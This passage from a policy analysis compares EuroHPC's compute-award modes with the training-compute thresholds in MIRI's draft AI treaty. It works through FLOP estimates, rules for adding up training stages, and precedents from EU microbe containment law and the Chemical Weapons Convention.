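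Scher and colleagues rate an Nvidia H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in FP16, the standard 16-bit format. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that, a plausible rate for well-tuned software. Each chip then performs 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second, and a full Playground award comes to:

5,000 × 3,600 × 3.96 × 10^14 ≈ 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP

That is a little below the 10^22 FLOP above which the draft requires approval. But developers can also train in 8-bit formats, which are less precise and about twice as fast. Tübingen ML Cloud's specification page *H100* lists a top 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model. Without sparsity, the top speed is 1,979 trillion. A run that achieves 50% of that performs 990 trillion operations per second, which equals the chip's top speed in 16-bit.

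Scher and colleagues call this rate "realistic but optimistic" and use it in their example of 16 H100s that reach 10^22 FLOP, the draft's approval threshold, in about a week. This takes about 2,800 GPU hours, or just over half a Playground award.

The table applies both rates to the size limits of the EuroHPC modes, assuming that every chip is an H100, each node has four chips, and the project uses its whole award on one training run.

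| Award | GPU hours | FLOP at the 16-bit rate | FLOP at the 8-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground maximum | 5,000 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Fast Lane minimum | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Fast Lane maximum | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| AI for Science maximum | 360,000 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Large Scale ceiling in 2025 | 2,400,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
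| Large Scale ceiling on MareNostrum 5 in 2026 | 4,644,864 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

A full Playground award could fall above or below the approval threshold, depending on the number format. Every full Fast Lane award would need approval, and at the 8-bit rate would also exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

The Lisbon startup's second project was post-training. It used 32,000 GPU hours to fine-tune an openly available model, which would come to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s at the 8-bit rate. The draft treaty would therefore ban the project, whereas EuroHPC would give the startup an answer in four working days.

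### Where the ban would fall

Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100 hours at the 8-bit rate and about 700,000 at the 16-bit rate. The draft's ban would therefore start at 6% to 15% of the Large Scale ceiling that Granted gives for MareNostrum 5. A project that used its full monthly limit on that machine would reach 10^24 FLOP in 25 to 62 days.

A year at the monthly limit on MareNostrum 5 would supply 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit rate, enough to train either the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and described models trained with that much compute as near the frontier in 2025.

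At the 8-bit rate, the same year would supply about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the level at which the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission. The EU could thus give a startup enough free computing time to make the startup subject to its strictest rules for AI models.

### The same award on a different chip

The older chips in Leonardo are A100s, according to IT4Innovations. At the earlier Leonardo example's rate of 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second, a developer needs far more GPU hours to reach each limit in MIRI's draft:

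| Limit in the draft | H100 hours, 8-bit rate | H100 hours, 16-bit rate | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 2,800 | 7,000 | 18,500 |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 28,000 | 70,000 | 185,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 280,000 | 700,000 | 1,850,000 |

The startup's plan to train its own model called for 614,400 GPU hours. If it used them all in one run, the run would take 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on Leonardo, 8.8 × 10^23 on H100s at the 16-bit rate and 2.2 × 10^24 on H100s at the 8-bit rate. Under the draft, the startup could apply for approval in the first two cases but not in the third, while EuroHPC would send all three to the same panel.

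A project's legality could even depend on how efficient its software is. AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, a competition for AI developers, offered winners €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on Leonardo or LUMI to use on a large model within 12 months. On Leonardo, 2 million GPU hours come to about 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the ban's threshold. If the winner's software ran 10% slower, the same hours would come to less than the threshold.

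A treaty that used GPU hours would therefore need a separate limit for each type of chip. To be certain that a run stayed below 10^22 FLOP, the authority would also have to assume that the chips worked at full 8-bit speed throughout. Developers could then use only about 1,400 H100 hours without approval, and the authority would have to review many runs that were well below the threshold.

Some earlier arms treaties could limit a quantity more closely tied to the danger than training compute is. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Kilotons measure the size of the explosion, whereas FLOP measure only the computation used to train a model.

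These size mismatches are specific to MIRI's thresholds, and drafters could choose others. With the cap of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposed, even the largest award in the table would be 60 to 150 times too small to reach the ban. The two systems differ more deeply in what a developer has to do in each mode, and changing the thresholds would not change that.

### What each mode would be in a treaty

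By level of review, Playground looks like the permitted tier, Fast Lane like the notified tier and Large Scale like the authorised tier. The resemblance is weaker in what an applicant may do before getting an answer.

| EuroHPC mode | Nearest treaty tier | What they have in common | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Permitted | Nobody judges the merit of a small project | The user must apply and wait for access |
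| Fast Lane | Notified | Staff check a few facts quickly | The user cannot start without approval |
| Large Scale | Authorised | Experts can refuse a project on its substance | A refusal covers only EuroHPC's share of the machines |
| None | Prohibited | Nothing | EuroHPC has no size above which it forbids training |

EuroHPC JU requires an application even for Playground, whereas a developer in a treaty's permitted tier would submit nothing. Part of this difference arises because EuroHPC applicants want to use somebody else's computer. Leonardo's operators, for example, would have to open an account for a startup even if the law let anyone train a small model.

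Playground's forms give the JU a record of small projects, which a treaty authority would lack. With such a record, the authority could see, for example, that hundreds of developers were planning runs just below the approval threshold. But it would have to collect and store thousands of forms about harmless experiments, and a developer with something to hide could leave its project out.

Despite its speed, Fast Lane is legally a form of authorisation rather than notification. A company that has heard nothing from EuroHPC JU after four working days still cannot run its job. The grounds for refusal are very narrow, however, as in a driving test, where the examiner must pass anyone who drives well enough and cannot consider whether their journeys are worthwhile.

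MIRI's draft has something similar in its hardware rules. Its technical body, the CTB, must authorise sales of AI chips. Sales between member countries carry a presumption of approval, so the CTB should agree unless it has a reason not to, while sales to countries outside the agreement carry a presumption of denial. Chip-making equipment could supply a country with chips for many years, so even a sale between members has no presumption of approval and needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council.

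A treaty could apply the same idea to training by presuming approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP that use only listed methods. Developers planning larger runs would have to make a full case. The draft already lets the CTB create such a presumption for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but the presumption does not vary with the size of the run. Fast Lane is a better model for this presumption than for a notified tier, because the developer still has to wait for an answer.

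Large Scale comes closest to its treaty counterpart. According to Granted's copy of the call, applicants must justify both "the need for and the capacity to use" a large allocation, and cannot start until the panel approves. AI for Science works similarly for researchers. Both modes show that experts can make such decisions on a regular timetable. However, the JU wants approved projects to use their hours, whereas a treaty authority would lose nothing if an approved run never took place.

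On this comparison, all of the AI modes are forms of authorisation, with different amounts of review. EuroHPC has no notified tier, in which a developer files a notice and starts work, so treaty drafters would have to look elsewhere for rules on how one should operate.

### Above the largest award

The Large Scale ceiling limits how much one proposal can request on a particular machine. Developers who need more can look for a larger machine, and the EU is preparing to provide some. In *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), EuroHPC JU promises enough computing power to train advanced models, with a particular focus on startups and other small companies.

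Pelegrin expects a gigafactory to have more than 100,000 chips. Working together, 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's ban threshold in about seven hours at the 16-bit rate, or about three at the 8-bit rate. Newer chips would need less time.

EuroHPC rejects some applicants regardless of their projects' merits. It excludes companies from ineligible countries, and it turns everyone away when a machine is full. But an excluded company could run the same project if it moved to an eligible country, and a full machine becomes available again when it has room. Neither restriction is based on the training run itself being unacceptable, so EuroHPC's rules would not help treaty drafters decide where a ban should start or how to enforce it.

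### Scarcity, merit and danger

The main objection to using EuroHPC as a template is that the JU examines large requests closely to protect other users' computing time, whereas a treaty authority would do so because the resulting model might be dangerous.

Under the EuroHPC JU's 2021 commercial rules, paying customers skipped peer review. They covered the cost of using the machine, so they did not have to show that their projects deserved a public subsidy. A safety authority could not let a company pay to skip its review, since payment would not make the model safer.

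The criteria can also conflict. Large Scale is for "high-impact, high-gain innovative research", according to the call text that Granted copied. IT4Innovations advises applicants to the largest classical modes to have "ambitious goals", which would probably also help applicants to Large Scale.

Suppose the panel receives two proposals for 600,000 GPU hours each. One is for a model that reads Portuguese insurance claims slightly better than existing software. The other is for a general-purpose agent that can write, test and install programs for days without help. The panel would probably give the agent higher marks for innovation and impact because it could do more things in more places with less supervision. A safety reviewer would worry about it more for much the same reasons.

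A project with more merit is not always more dangerous. A model that predicts which patients will respond to a cancer drug could have a large impact and be of little use to an attacker. A treaty therefore could not just reverse the JU's scores and approve the lowest-scoring projects, but would need to assess danger separately.

Mistaken approvals also have different consequences. If the panel picks a poor project, the JU loses computing time, which Granted values at more than $15 million for the largest awards, but others can use the machine again when the award ends. If a treaty authority approves a dangerous model, the developer can copy it, and closing the developer's account will not remove the copies. The JU can therefore accept a few doubtful projects to keep its decisions fast, but a treaty authority that shared the drafters' view of the risk would have to accept delays and refuse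 some harmless projects.

The size of a computing award is also a poor guide to some dangers among the companies EuroHPC serves. The startups Interface interviewed in Poland were building applied products for fields such as healthcare, defence and space, rather than the most advanced language models. A defence startup with a Fast Lane award might do more harm than a company that used twenty times as much computing to train a model to translate legal documents.

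The size of a training run is more informative about superintelligence, the danger that most concerns MIRI. Scher and colleagues argue that, as of mid-2025, more general and capable models took correspondingly larger training runs. This supports a size limit meant to prevent superintelligence more than one meant to prevent every harmful use of AI.

### Keeping the procedure and changing the criteria

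The best reply to the objection is that a treaty could borrow the JU's procedure without its criteria. It could keep the size bands, application forms, deadlines and expert panels, and have the panels judge safety instead of innovation and impact. For the Lisbon startup's largest project, a panel might assess what the model could do, how well the company protects it from theft, and whether the company could stop the run if something went wrong.

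The quick factual check would still work fairly well after this change. A reviewer with access to the code could find out within days whether the FLOP estimate was right, whether the developer used only listed training methods, and whether the project started from an existing model. These questions have definite answers, like the JU's questions about eligibility and hardware.

The scoring system would need more work. Suppose a treaty used the pass marks that EuroHPC JU (2024) set in its older AI call, 3 out of 5 on each criterion and 10 in total, with higher scores meaning less danger:

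| Project | Limited abilities | Protection from theft | Ability to stop the run | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, adequate safeguards | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | Passes |
| More capable model, adequate safeguards | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Fails |
| More capable model, excellent plan for stopping | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | Passes |

The first two results seem sensible, since a weak model needs less protection. The third is harder to defend. An excellent plan for stopping the run does not help if somebody has already stolen the model, yet the extra two points make up for security that would otherwise not be good enough. A treaty could avoid this by replacing the total score with a minimum for each safeguard, and raising those minimums with the model's expected abilities.

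Changing the criteria would also change how applicants describe their models. A company that wants free computing time now has an incentive to tell the panel how powerful its model will be, so the panel mainly has to watch for exaggeration. If power counted against the project, the same company would call its model narrow and modest. Reviewers could no longer rely on the applicant's description and would need to see the code and data, as MIRI's draft requires. The JU did not design its online form and ten-day deadline for that kind of review.

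The timing of the review would also have to change. If "dangerous abilities" replaced "impact" as a criterion, the panel would have to judge them from a plan. A panel can tell from a plan whether an idea is new, but not what the trained model will be able to do.

A treaty could get around this by approving a run in stages. The startup might get permission for the first 25 days of its 100-day run, then hand over a checkpoint for testing before it continued. Large Scale access already includes a progress report partway through a project, which would be a natural point for the test. But the company writes that report itself, while testing a checkpoint would take independent specialists and time on the machine.

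Companies also have less reason to cooperate with a treaty authority than with EuroHPC. They apply to EuroHPC for free computing time and for help from the AI Factories, which Adra (2025) lists as onboarding support in Playground and expert support in Fast Lane. A treaty authority would offer them only permission to do what they could previously do without asking.

Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses could encourage countries to join. Members could similarly give approved developers time on shared machines, where an independent host would keep the records. This might appeal to a startup, but it would matter little to a company that already owned 100,000 chips.

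The JU's original criteria might become useful again under MIRI's draft, which allows the Executive Council to cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and for modest growth in approved uses. If the cap made chips scarce, safe projects would have to compete for them, and a panel could choose the winners by innovation and impact, as the JU does now. A separate safety review would have to come first, because a panel that scored safety and merit together might approve a very promising project despite weak safeguards.

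## What counts as one project or one training run

EuroHPC limits the GPU hours that a project may use, while a treaty like MIRI's draft would limit the computing used to train each model. A startup with 50,000 GPU hours could train fifty small models that take 1,000 hours each, and the treaty would assess each one separately. A large model may draw on several projects, machines and countries, so an official who looks at only one of those projects would underestimate the computing used to train it.

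A treaty would therefore need an aggregation rule, which says which awards, users or training stages to add together before applying a limit.

### Repeat awards

Suppose the Lisbon startup finishes its Fast Lane project and wants another. Neither EuroHPC JU's Fast Lane call nor its FAQs contain a limit on repeat awards, simultaneous awards or awards to related companies, although the Terms of Reference or the access policy may contain one.

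Playground has a looser restriction. EuroHPC JU intends the mode for new or entry-level users, so reviewers could reasonably send a company with several past awards to Fast Lane.

Repeat awards happen in classical supercomputing. The University of Stuttgart points its physicists to two successful applications for Development access, one from 2023 for Vega and one from 2025 for LUMI and MareNostrum 5. Its guide also describes Extreme Scale projects as renewable after a year.

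EuroHPC JU fixed each project's total award under its 2024 AI call, so a team that needed more time would have had to apply again, and its work would then have appeared in the records as two projects. This does the JU little harm, because it can count the machine time each award uses. It would matter more to a treaty authority, because further training under the second award might turn an acceptable model into a prohibited one.

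### Twenty small awards and one large one

Twenty Fast Lane awards of 50,000 GPU hours each equal one Large Scale award of a million GPU hours. On H100 chips at the 16-bit rate used earlier, each small award provides about 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and all twenty provide about 1.4 × 10^24. How a treaty would count the twenty awards depends on who holds them and what they produce.

| Who uses the twenty awards | Most GPU hours held by one company | Most FLOP in one model |
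|---|---|---|
| Twenty companies, each training its own model | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| One company training twenty separate models | 1,000,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| One company training one model in twenty stages | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Twenty companies training one model together | 50,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

EuroHPC's published size bands include no rule for adding these awards together. Each request is small enough for Fast Lane, but a single request for a million hours would go to the expert panel.

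A rule that added up each company's hours would flag the company with twenty separate models, none of which is near MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP, but miss the over-limit model that twenty companies train together. Adding up the FLOP in each model would get both cases right. However, the authority would have to know which awards went into which model, and the hosts' scheduler records do not contain that information.

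### How the drafters count stages

Scher and colleagues express their limits in "total training FLOP", which suggests adding up every stage. But the wording matters a great deal for the draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

For the company that trains one model in twenty stages, the last nineteen could count as post-training if the first stage is the initial run. Each is below 10^23 FLOP, but any two total 1.4 × 10^23. The company could finish all nineteen if the limit applied to each stage, but only one if it applied to their sum. The drafters would also need to say whether a run that stops for repairs and resumes from a checkpoint is still the initial run.

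The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a fuller answer. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model, even after release. When checking a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold for notifying the Commission, the provider should count all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

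| Computation spent on | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff better methods | No |
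| Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate | No |

The last exclusion could be a serious weakness in a treaty. A small model trained to imitate a large one may be much more capable than inspectors would expect from its own training computation. Even if the treaty did not count the large model's FLOP toward the small model's total, it should require the developer to name the large model so that inspectors know what to test for.

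The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are within 30% of the true figure. That margin is reasonable when crossing the threshold leads to a notice and some extra duties. If crossing 10^24 FLOP were banned, a developer who estimated 9 × 10^23 could have broken the ban by using 1.17 × 10^24. To be sure of staying below the limit, the developer would have to keep the estimate under about 7.7 × 10^23.

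### When somebody else modifies a model

Many companies start from a model that another developer trained. The Commission does not want each of them to take on a provider's full duties, so it looks at how much training computation they add. A company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

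Suppose a developer trains a language model with 10^24 FLOP. A medical software company adapts it using 2 × 10^23, and a hospital group then adapts that version with another 2 × 10^23. Neither adaptation uses a third of the original compute, but together they use 40%. The Commission gives no rule for adding them together. It expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now, and set that threshold mainly with future modifications in mind.

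The rule also depends on knowing the model's past. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original computation, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. (The Commission uses 10^23 as a rough sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.)

This could affect the Lisbon startup, whose fine-tuning project used 32,000 GPU hours, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP on H100s at the 16-bit rate. If the original model took 10^24 FLOP to train, the project is far below the one-third mark. If nobody knows how much compute the original took, perhaps because its developer kept poor records, the project is above the substitute limit. The startup could then become a provider and have to write documents and maintain a copyright policy.

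These guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission plans to revise them as technology and practice change. A treaty's counting rules would also need a way to change, and each new version would need to take effect on a fixed date so that two countries did not count the same model differently.

### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Counting is fairly simple when a developer trains a model on a fixed collection of text, but harder when the model helps produce its own training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Developers can also have a model write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, and keep only the best examples. In both methods, much of the computation may go into output that isn't used in the final training step.

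Suppose the startup has its 7-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens of practice material and trains on the best tenth. Writing a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on one, so the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token falls to two:

Generating: 2 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Training: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

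The project is below MIRI's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP if only the training counts, but the startup needs approval if generating the material counts too, because the total is then 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft's definition of a training run is based on adjusting parameters and allows either reading, particularly if the startup generates the material weeks before it trains.

The Commission counts computation in two ways. To decide whether a model without systemic risk counts as general-purpose, it includes only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it also includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The same approach would include the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, although the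 Commission excludes the computation used to train a separate reward model to score them.

A treaty would do better with a single total that included the discarded material. Developers would then have to record which model generated each data set, how many tokens it generated and the date. They would need to do this at the time, because the final data set contains no trace of what they threw away.

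### One model on several machines

Europe already supports projects that can train one model on several supercomputers. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission and the JU launched in February 2026, offers a single project up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year on one or more machines, according to Granted. The winner must build a model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters.

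If the JU measured capacity by the 30,324 GPUs it had running in January 2026, 2.5% of that capacity for a year would be about 6.6 million GPU hours. That could be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on A100s or 2.4 × 10^25 on H100s at the 8-bit rate. The total could therefore be above or below the EU's threshold for notifying the Commission, and an official would need records from every machine involved to work out which.

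A treaty would have to combine those records across borders as well. Suppose a company trains one model with a million GPU hours on Leonardo, in Italy, and 400,000 on MareNostrum 5, in Spain:

| Machine | GPU hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 1,000,000 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 400,000 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

If a model's training were split between countries, each government would report a run that inspectors could approve, even though the model as a whole would be above the ban's threshold. The treaty could require a lead organisation to file one report covering every site, and each host to confirm its own part. EU practice offers a starting point, since the Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of the consortium's model.

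Sites can also be part of the same gigafactory without working on the same model. The Council of the EU provided for AI gigafactories with sites in one or more countries, as long as one site is large enough to be a gigafactory by itself. Two of those sites might train a model together and later run unrelated jobs. An aggregation rule based on ownership would count the unrelated jobs together. To avoid this, the hosts would have to record which jobs worked on the same model.

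### When the same computation goes further

Algorithmic progress complicates any total that covers several years, because later training achieves more with the same FLOP.

Suppose the startup updates its model once a year from 2026 to 2028, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. The updates add up to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If progress continued at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold gain each year, the 2027 update would do as much as three of the 2026 ones, and the 2028 update as much as nine:

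(1 + 3 + 9) × 9 × 10^22 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 terms

This is a rough guide, because new methods may help less with a model first trained using old ones. It still suggests that a plain FLOP total could badly understate how much a model has improved.

A treaty could give later computation more weight, but governments would then have to agree on the rate of progress every year, and each would favour the estimate that suited its own companies. Continuing to count plain FLOP and lowering the thresholds from time to time would be simpler. Developers would have to record the date of every stage so that the authority could tell which threshold applied. The drafters would also have to decide how to treat a model that is partway through training when the threshold drops. They could accept the completed stages and apply the new threshold to any further training.

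The JU has no reason to change its own size bands when training methods improve, because an award takes the same machine time from other users whatever the company achieves with it.

### What an aggregation rule needs

To add up training fairly, an authority has to know whose work it is. LUMI (2026) requires users to register with an email address from their organisation, which links a person to an employer but not the employer to its parent company. The EU's definition of an SME already accounts for company groups by adding in all the staff of companies under common control, and a proportional share where one company owns between 25% and 50% of another. The JU has to apply that definition to decide who qualifies for free access, so it has reason to collect ownership details that a common user identity would also need.

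A project's identity should cover partners as well as the main applicant. According to LUMI, research projects from outside Europe can use EuroHPC's share of the machine by working with a European group or company, provided the principal investigator is in an eligible country. A register that listed only the investigator would omit the partners. LUMI's usage records may not make up for this omission, because its trainers told users in 2024 that they could not see how many hours each project member had used.

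A model history would start with any existing model the developer built on and list each later stage with its FLOP, date, site and generated data. EuroHPC users already produce some of this information. Under the 2024 call, they had to cite in their publications a project number and every machine they used, and the JU could publish their final reports a year after the award ended. A reader might piece together the history of a published model from these publications and reports, but not the history of a model that a company kept private.

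The separate bodies that allocate computing time would also have to use a shared register. A company headquartered in one of the countries that paid for LUMI can apply for time from both that country's share of the machine and EuroHPC's. Each body may give the same project a different number, so the two awards could look like unrelated work. Commercial data centres would have to use the register too, or it would leave out much of the training that a treaty is meant to cover.

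The look-back period is how far back the authority counts. For a user's total, a year might be enough to reveal a series of closely spaced awards. A model's total should have no cut-off, since its parameters keep the effect of old training. The Commission also counts over a model's whole life, although a treaty would need a different rule for models that already existed when it began.

### The cost to honest small users

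These records would mostly concern people doing nothing dangerous. The Lisbon startup used up to 45,000 GPU hours in its Playground and Fast Lane awards. Suppose it then asks for 10,000 more to test an unrelated model that sorts customer emails. If EuroHPC added up each company's awards over a year, the total would be 55,000. The request would move to Large Scale, and the startup could wait up to 60 days instead of four working days to run a small experiment.

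A treaty could avoid most of this delay by applying limits only to the model totals. If a company's user total was high, the authority would ask which models it was training. The startup could answer that the email model was new and small, and continue training while an official checked.

Open models need a special rule. If the compute used to train a model counted toward the total of any company that fine-tuned it, a company starting from a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban before doing any training of its own. The draft treaty avoids this by setting a separate limit for post-training. For models that predate the treaty, an aggregation rule should do the same and count only the compute that developers add afterwards. Developers would still have to name the original model, but they would not have to reconstruct how it was trained.

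Paperwork would remain even with these adjustments. If 5,000 small developers each spent two working days a year on model histories, that would total 10,000 days, about the annual work of 45 full-time employees. The scheduler could fill in the chips, dates and running times automatically, so the developer would only have to identify the model and its data. The treaty could also excuse developers from filing anything until they had added 10^21 FLOP to a model, which takes about 700 GPU hours on H100s at the 16-bit rate. They would still need to keep a private tally, because they may not know when they run a few short experiments that these will become the first stages of something much larger.

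## Graded permissions in chemical and biological regulation

EuroHPC and MIRI's draft both sort projects mainly by size. Microbes and toxic chemicals can kill in tiny amounts, so their regulators also have to consider how dangerous the work is. Their systems include a notified tier and an outright ban, both of which EuroHPC lacks.

### Four risk classes for modified microbes

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs the "contained use" of genetically modified microbes, which means work in places such as laboratories where barriers keep the microbes away from people and the environment. It sorts this work into four classes by risk, from negligible in class 1 to high in class 4.

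Each laboratory classifies its own work. It begins with the harmful properties of the original microbe, the genetic material it plans to insert and the vector that carries this material into the cell. It then considers the activity, including its scale, which can raise or lower the risk. A laboratory that is unsure which class applies must take the stricter precautions, unless the national authority agrees there is enough evidence for lighter ones.

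Class 1 laboratories do not have to restrict access, but class 2 laboratories do. Class 4 laboratories also need an airlock, filters on incoming and outgoing air, and a complete change of clothes for anyone who enters or leaves.

The directive does not set a volume above which work moves up a class. Microbes reproduce, so a small leak can become a large problem. AI models are similar, since a thief needs only one copy.

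This also means the directive needs no rule for adding up small amounts. A laboratory that splits a class 3 experiment into ten parts will usually have ten class 3 experiments, and it needs consent for all of them. Under a size limit, each part might have been too small to need consent.

### When silence allows work to begin

Users must notify the national authority before first using premises for this kind of work. The wait that follows depends on the class of the work and on what the authority has already cleared the premises for.

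| Class | Premises | What the laboratory must do | If the authority does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already notified | Keep a record of its risk assessment | Work goes ahead |
| 2 | Already cleared for class 2 or higher | Notify | Work can start at once |
| 2 | Not yet cleared for class 2 | Notify and wait 45 days | Work can start after 45 days |
| 3 or 4 | Already cleared for the same class or higher | Get written consent, due within 45 days | Work does not start |
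| 3 or 4 | Not yet cleared for that class | Get written consent, due within 90 days | Work does not start |

Class 2 therefore requires notification, and classes 3 and 4 require authorisation. Suppose a laboratory in new premises notifies a class 2 project on 1 March. If it hears nothing, it can start on 15 April. If the authority asks a question and the laboratory takes 12 days to answer, those days do not count towards the waiting period, so the start date moves to 27 April. The directive does not limit how often the authority can pause this period.

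Even if a project began because the authority did not respond, the authority can later suspend or end it on learning something that significantly changes the risk. Laboratories must report such information as soon as possible. An AI treaty with a notified tier would also need the power to suspend or end work in progress.

Clearing the premises first also saves the authority work, because it does not have to delay each later class 2 project there. Inspectors under an AI treaty could similarly clear a data centre once and then let developers start smaller runs there after giving notice. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in person.

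### The directive in practice

Governments report to the European Commission every three years on their experience with the directive. The Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) summarises the reports for 2022 to 2024 from the 27 EU members, Iceland and Norway. None of these countries recorded an accident, which the directive defines as a significant, unintended release that could be hazardous. Five reported lesser incidents, such as power cuts and minor leaks, which the authorities judged not to pose significant risks.

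That is a good record, but it depends on who decides what is significant. According to the European Commission, the authorities in most cases rely on the judgement of biosafety officers, who usually work for the laboratory itself. It is also hard to tell how many accidents there would have been without the directive.

Between them, France, Italy, Norway and Austria reported that inspectors had found breaches such as laboratories starting work without notifying the authorities, or using facilities not approved for the containment level they needed. Laboratories usually corrected these problems when told to.

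Nine countries described difficulties running their notification systems, including missed legal deadlines caused by too few staff and heavy workloads. Such delays hold up class 3 work but not class 2 work.

Even the Commission's summary is unclear about this difference. It lists first-time class 2 uses among those that need prior consent, whereas the directive lets them start after 45 days if the authority has not replied. Wherever a treaty sets a deadline for a reply, it should state whether work may start if none arrives.

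### A ban that applies at any quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in Paris in 1993, regulates chemicals by purpose as well as by hazard and quantity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the treaty. The OPCW's full text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, commits each member "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons.

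A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and amount fit that purpose. A gram of the nerve agent sarin is therefore illegal if it is intended for an attack, even though a kilogram can be legal for testing gas masks. But a laboratory with a hundred times the sarin its tests could use would have trouble showing that all of it was for testing.

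The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors visit. The ban on weapons does not depend on these lists. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it to poison people in war is illegal. Schedule 1 gained four entries in June 2020. The ban already covered those chemicals, and listing them added stricter monitoring.

A chemical's schedule depends on both its hazard and its industrial use. Schedule 1 is for chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which are very dangerous and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which are also deadly, but industry may produce them in bulk. Strict controls on Schedule 3 chemicals would disrupt a lot of ordinary manufacturing.

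### The thresholds in each schedule

*Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty's rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It also may not acquire more than 1 tonne in any year.

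National governments approve the facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals. They must tell the OPCW about a new facility at least 180 days before it begins operating, and agree with the OPCW on how inspections will work. The facility cannot open without that agreement, though the OPCW does not judge whether the research is worthwhile. A treaty could likewise require every large data centre to have an inspection agreement before its first big training run.

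Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything to the OPCW. The next rule covers "more than 100 g", so a laboratory that makes exactly 100 g is covered by neither rule. A thousand laboratories in one country, each just under the limit, could together make nearly 100 kg a year undeclared, about a tenth of what the country may hold.

Schedules 2 and 3 have separate thresholds for declaration and inspection. The table draws on two pages from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Precursors are the ingredients of toxic chemicals.

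| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has another notified tier, in which governments must declare planned work but the treaty does not require anyone to approve it. Each government declares its sites' plans at least 60 days before the year begins and can add later plans up to five days before the work starts. In Schedule 2, routine inspections begin at ten times the declaration threshold, so the OPCW knows about many smaller sites without having to visit them.

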